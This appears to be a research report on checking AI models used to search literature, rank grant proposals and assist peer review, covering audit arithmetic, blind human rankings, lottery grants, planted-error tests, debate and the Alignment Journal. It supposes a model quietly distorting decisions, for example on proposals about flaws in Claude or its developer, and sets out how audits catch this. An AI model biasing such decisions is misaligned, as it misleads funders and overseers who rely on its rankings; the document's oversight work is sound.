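Finding out what a search missed requires a log of the queries, the databases, the date, every result and the reason for each exclusion. The log has to start before the first filter is applied. Arb Research's team checked a list by hand for wrongly excluded links, but a model had already removed some links.

A person can check a log of excluded papers by reading a random sample. The Claude database of AI safety papers excluded about 5,000 candidates. If 1% of those exclusions were mistakes, the database is missing about 50 relevant papers, and checking 300 exclusions would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At a minute per abstract, that takes five hours. The log doesn't include papers that the search never returned, so someone also has to search in a different way.

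The second search may be less independent of the first than it looks. The Alignment Journal's planners point out that some tools that search by meaning learned from citations which topics are related. If two groups study the same problem in different words and never cite each other, a citation search and such a tool could both miss the connection. Reading a forum's archive month by month avoids this, and so does asking a critic of a conclusion to name the best evidence against it. The overlap between the two searches then gives a rough estimate of how many sources both missed.

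The remedy for distorted summaries is to link each claim to the passage that supports it. In Singha Roy and colleagues' tests, giving research agents the full documents and instructing them to match their claims to the evidence cut misleading conclusions by more than half. People still need to check some of the linked passages. If 20% of a report's claims lack support, checking ten at random will find at least one unsupported claim about 89% of the time. Software can already confirm that a reference exists, but the journal's planners found that robust tools for checking whether it supports the claim are only starting to appear. None of these checks would reveal that the report left out an important study.

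### Blind human rankings

People can check a model's ranking by ranking some of the same proposals themselves. The sample should be random and include proposals that the model rejected, and people should record their rankings before they see the model's. The Corrigibility Research Fund's manager made notes before seeing Claude's verdicts. Without those notes, nobody could have told how often Claude had changed the manager's mind.

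In The Unjournal's *Research candidates for evaluation*, AI models score papers by how useful it would be to commission an expert evaluation of them, and the team makes the final choice. Human raters can hide all existing scores until they have given their own. The Unjournal also publishes a combined score, using weights it calls "admittedly ad hoc": 3 for the AI score, 1 for a quick human vote and 4 for a detailed rating by a team member. If the AI gives a paper 80 and a person quickly votes "no", which counts as 30, the combined score is 67.5. If a team member gives a detailed rating of 30 instead, the combined score is about 51.

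Reliable human rankings are expensive. Yusuf's grant reviewers had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with each other. If we treat that as an ordinary correlation, the average ranking of three reviewers would correlate at about 0.49 with that of another three, and the average of eight at about 0.72 with that of another eight. Ranking 60 proposals at ten minutes each would take three reviewers 30 hours in total and eight reviewers 80 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid AI safety researchers, this would cost $4,500 for three reviewers or $12,000 for eight.

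Having reviewers discuss proposals in pairs might make their rankings more reliable, though the evidence for this is weak. Training a model on expert ratings has fixed some of its mistakes in judging arguments, but a model trained on ratings from the funder's own reviewers would also learn any biases they share.

### How many decisions to audit

An audit looks for decisions that a model's bias has distorted. If a share *p* of decisions are distorted, an auditor recognizes a share *r* of the distorted ones, and the auditor checks *n* decisions at random, the chance of catching at least one is

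1 − (1 − *pr*)ⁿ

The table assumes that 5% of decisions are distorted.

| Decisions checked | Chance that the sample contains a distorted one | Chance of catching one if the auditor recognizes one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 300 | Over 99.9% | 95% |

An audit of 60 decisions that finds no problems is good evidence that fewer than 5% are distorted only if the auditor recognizes every distortion. If the auditor recognizes only one in five, up to about 24% of decisions could be distorted even though the audit found nothing. If 5% of decisions were distorted, a sample of 60 would almost certainly include at least one, but this auditor would still be more likely than not to find none.

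Recognition rates are probably low for research proposals. When comparing two applications, Yusuf's reviewers would disagree about which was better roughly 42% of the time. If an auditor disagreed with a model equally often, the auditor would doubt about 25 of 60 decisions even if bias had affected none of them.

Checking decisions on the topics where distortion is most likely is more efficient than checking at random. Suppose 5% of all decisions are distorted, and they all concern one topic that makes up a tenth of the proposals, such as research on flaws in Claude. Half of the decisions on that topic are then distorted, and checking 29 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, even if the checker recognizes only one in five distorted decisions. The funder has to guess the right topic, so it should still check some decisions at random. For this kind of bias, it works even better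 to compare the AI's decisions on matched proposals that differ only in the company they name, because nobody has to recognize a distortion by reading.

### Funding some rejected proposals

People can reread a rejected proposal to judge it again, but they have to fund the project to find out what it would have produced. A funder could therefore reserve a few grants for rejected proposals chosen by lottery. Some research funders already draw lots among proposals that reviewers rate about equally. To find out what useful work a model is rejecting, a funder would also have to include proposals the model ranked low. People should first remove any that would be dangerous to carry out.

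A small fund would learn little from a single lottery. If one rejected proposal in ten would have led to valuable research, three lottery grants have a 27% chance of including at least one such proposal. It takes 29 grants to reach 95%, so a fund making three per round would have to combine its results over about ten rounds or share them with other funds.

A funder can give some proposals a better chance of winning than others, such as 1 in 10 for those on which the model and human reviewers disagreed and 1 in 100 for the rest. When it estimates how much good work it has rejected, it counts each success from the first group as ten and each from the second as 100. This directs most of the money to the more informative cases without biasing the estimate, but a single success in the second group could change the result a great deal.

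The lottery grants replace the lowest-ranked proposals that would otherwise have been funded. If the ranking is mostly noise near the cut-off, little is lost by funding a proposal just below it instead, but funding one from the bottom of the list may lose more. Results can take years, and whoever judges them shouldn't know which projects came from the lottery. Even then, the judges may undervalue an unusual project for the same reasons the model did.

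### Planted errors, compressed research and finished projects

Researchers can measure an auditor's recognition rate by planting errors and counting how many the auditor finds. Bowkis and colleagues propose doing this for a whole body of research. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with help from other agents. The aim is to learn which types of error get past reviewers, how serious they are and which review methods work best.

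The test that Biswas and colleagues built for AAAI-26 is a simpler version of the proposed test. They started from 120 accepted papers and put one error in each paper they altered. Others can reuse this method on papers from a different field. The proposed test would be harder because the hidden fault might be an assumption shared by ten papers, each of which looks sound by itself.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of how often an auditor recognizes errors. If an auditor finds four of 20 planted errors, the true recognition rate could be from about 6% to 44%. If 5% of decisions are distorted, the auditor could need from about 140 to 1,050 checks for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

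Planted errors can also be easier to find than real ones, as they were for the flaw detector in the 2024 RLHF study, so a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a reviewer will catch real ones. A low score is still a good reason not to rely on that reviewer.

Bowkis and colleagues also propose compressing a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check closely. An agent would design these studies to capture as much as possible of the original papers' findings. A separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the original conclusions. More accurate predictions would produce a higher score, and developers could train agents to raise that score.

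The score measures how well the new studies represent the old ones, so if the original papers share a false assumption, a perfect compression will preserve it. Compression could also lose rare findings. If ten of 1,601 papers contradict the rest, omitting all ten could still allow correct predictions for the other 99.4%, although those ten might matter most to a safety assessment. Giving extra weight to papers that disagree with the majority would reduce this problem.

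Another proposal is to test models on research that finished after their training data ends, so that the researchers know the outcome but the model doesn't. For example, researchers could give an agent the early notes, code and meeting records from a completed project, ask it to continue the work, and compare its choices with those of people. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, to measure how much AI help improves the non-experts' answers.

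Tests on finished research can show whether a model correctly predicts that an experiment will fail. They are less useful for checking whether the model can judge if an experiment is worth running, since people may still disagree about that afterwards. They also leave out projects that nobody funded. Each new model needs a fresh set of projects, because it may have learned the outcomes of the old ones in training.

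### What debate still lacks

Debate is one of several scalable oversight methods that break a hard question into easier ones. Two AI systems argue about whether a piece of work is flawed until they reach a single step that the answer depends on. A person then has to judge only that step.

Breaking a problem into smaller questions works well for checking a mathematical proof, because one false step is enough to invalidate it. Bowkis and colleagues identify two problems with using this method for alignment research. First, some of the smaller questions are still matters of judgement, such as how much one can infer about a much more capable model from an experiment on a small one. Second, most existing methods assume that one person can answer each small question correctly, but experts may disagree on questions like this. Breaking up the problem still helps if the parts are easier to judge than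 the whole, though nobody yet knows how often that is true in alignment research.

The other problem is combining the answers. A judge could correctly estimate how likely each study is to be wrong and still misjudge the overall risk, because studies that share an assumption can all be wrong if it is false. No existing method handles this satisfactorily.

Debate over a research proposal could expose a factual mistake or a missing reference, but it may not settle disagreements about priorities, such as those in the TASTE study.

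Some researchers suggest reversing the roles, so that people argue and an AI system decides. The Alignment Journal's planners describe a 2025 proposal by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Xiaoli Xu, in which authors and reviewers each try to convince an AI arbitrator. The idea is that following a dispute in which both sides explain themselves is easier than reviewing a paper from scratch. The supporting experiments used one real rejection from the ICLR conference. The planners think the method is much more promising for settling factual disputes than for judging a paper's importance.

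### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal tries to make careful review by human experts more common, since even good forum posts may never get it. It plans to pay reviewers, publish their names and a summary of their views, and use AI for selected editorial tasks.

Under its starting pay scale, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 per page, doubled for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. The reviewer who writes the public summary gets $300 more. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one delivered two weeks early, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The planners consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable. Some reviewers can't accept the money, including most staff of government bodies such as the AI Security Institute.

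The summary, originally called a reviewer abstract, explains a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who should read it. It gives readers much more information than acceptance alone. Reviewers stay anonymous during the review. The journal normally names them if it accepts the paper but keeps their names secret if it rejects it, so a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected may face no public consequences.

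The organisers tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, at a planned cost of about $850 per paper. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors, and authors and reviewers rarely clashed over the summaries. The organisers described the trial before making the payments or surveying the participants, so it provides little evidence that paying reviewers improves their work.

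The journal's plans for AI avoid most of the tasks that models do badly. Models will suggest reviewers, since an editor can ignore a bad suggestion. They will also look for mistakes that an editor can confirm by reading a paragraph or two. If this proves accurate enough, the journal may automatically return a flawed paper to its authors, who could resubmit it after considering the criticism. Reviewers may use any AI tools, but must disclose this use and take responsibility for what they write.

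The journal may later give reviewers private AI feedback on their drafts, and good evidence already supports this idea. At ICLR 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague or mistaken comments and sent suggestions to the reviewers. About 27% of those who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, better-written reviews don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

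In September 2026, the journal announced its scope and editors and began inviting selected submissions. It requires authors to state caveats as prominently as their seriousness deserves, for instance in the abstract. This should help authors whose caution might lower their scores from an AI reviewer. The journal normally declines benchmark papers, as well as tests of models' abilities or tendencies that make no theoretical or conceptual advance, so it will not check much of the experimental work that AI agents produce most easily.

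MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could submit. At the time, the journal's website listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. With so few papers, editors can check every AI suggestion by hand, but they will need a long time to collect enough cases to compare review methods reliably.

### Testing a review policy

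A large conference can compare review methods quickly. NeurIPS is running an experiment on its 2026 reviews, with reviewers and authors who agreed to take part. For each paper, it randomly assigns a reviewer to work without AI help, to use an LLM with little guidance, or to use one with more structured guidance. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews, then assess them without knowing which method the reviewer used. The organisers record all exchanges between reviewers and the LLM. No results had appeared by early December 2026.

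NeurIPS provides the LLM itself, so the logs will show how reviewers in the two assisted groups used it. Reviewers in the unassisted group might still use their own tools. More than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under the ICML 2026 ban admitted doing so. The area chairs' ratings measure how good a review seems, and a review can seem good while missing a serious error.

*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* (Gans, 2026) proposes a way to compare policies for showing AI assessments to reviewers, even when no one knows how good the papers really are. A journal would randomly choose whether neither, one or both of a paper's reviewers see the same AI assessment, then compare how much the reviewers disagree under each policy.

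A simplified version shows why this can work. Each reviewer's score is the paper's true quality plus an error. When an editor subtracts one score from the other, the true quality cancels out and only the errors remain. Let *u* be the average squared error of a reviewer without the AI assessment, *a* the average squared error of a reviewer with it, and *c* the part of the error that two reviewers share because they both read it. The average squared gap between the reviewers is then

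- 2*u* if neither sees the assessment
- *u* + *a* if one does
- 2*a* − 2*c* if both do

The editor can find the error in the reviewers' average score by measuring all three gaps and solving for *u*, *a* and *c*. The table uses invented values of *u* = 4, *a* = 2 and *c* = 1.5.

| Who sees the AI assessment | Average squared gap between reviewers | Average squared error of their combined score |
|---|---|---|
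| Neither | 8 | 2.00 |
| One | 6 | 1.50 |
| Both | 1 | 1.75 |

The reviewers agree most when both see the assessment, but their combined score is most accurate when only one does. An editor who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore make the mistake of showing it to both. Gans argues that giving the assessment to one reviewer can be the best choice because the other still investigates independently.

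The method can't detect a bias that affects every reviewer equally, such as favouring famous universities with or without AI help, because that bias cancels out along with the true quality. Its results could also be misleading if reviewers who weren't given the assessment got a similar one from their own chatbot.

Gans's argument also bears on the Alignment Journal's plan to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own. The delay prevents reviewers from copying the AI report, but if they know in advance which issues it will cover, they may still leave those issues to the AI.

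### A procedure for funders and laboratories

A funder could combine these checks as follows.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Fix the model version and instructions, and have each new version score a private set of old proposals first | Tests on papers show that updates can greatly change scores. The private set is a proposal. |
| Use models from at least two developers, average several readings from each, and rank proposals instead of using a fixed pass mark | Tested on papers. It reduces noise and corrects for strictness, but leaves many shared errors. |
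| Ask for specific criticisms linked to passages in the proposal, and have people check any that could change the decision | Tested on papers and research reports, but not on alignment proposals. |
| Have people rank a random sample before they see any AI output | The Unjournal offers blind rating, but its effect on decisions is unknown. |
| Have a person read every proposal that a model refuses to score or that the models disagree about | Proposed. It can't catch cases where all the models make the same mistake. |
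| Audit 60 random decisions and about 30 more on any topic where bias seems likely, and include some planted cases | The arithmetic is reliable, but auditors' recognition rates for proposals are unknown. |
| Give about a tenth of the grants by lottery to rejected proposals | Proposed. |

For a fund with 300 applications, having three models each read every application four times would cost less than $3,600 at AAAI-26 prices. Three people could rank 60 randomly chosen proposals and another 30 on a sensitive topic for about $6,750, and the same rankings could be used for the audit. The total is around $10,000, not counting the lottery grants and the time needed to check the models' criticisms.

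Checking AI review comments can take longer than expected. Tan (2026), in *AI-assisted Reviewing is Necessary and Should be Open*, describes OpenAIReview, a free tool that costs about $0.30 to $4 per paper to run. In a small test, its most thorough version made 247 comments on four papers. At two minutes per comment, an editor would need about two hours for each paper. Tan favours using AI to help authors improve their work but urges caution about using it to accept or reject papers, because every paper has limitations and listing them doesn't justify a rejection.

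A laboratory that uses AI to allocate computing power can test rejected ideas more cheaply than a funder can. Giving 29 rejected ideas ten agent-hours each would cost about $6,400 at the $22 per agent-hour of Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. If one in ten of those ideas were good and ten hours were enough to show it, the laboratory would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Conceptual work has no score to check, so the laboratory would need to use the blind rankings instead. Before an overall safety assessment, it should also list the assumptions behind each study and reserve some computing power to test the assumption that most of the studies share.

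The funder or laboratory should decide in advance what would make it stop using the model's rankings. A reasonable rule is to stop if the model agrees with the blind human rankings clearly less than those rankings agree with each other, or if the test with matched proposals shows a consistent bias. Even then, it could still use the model to find papers and point out errors. Until the model has passed both tests, a person should read every proposal before it is rejected.
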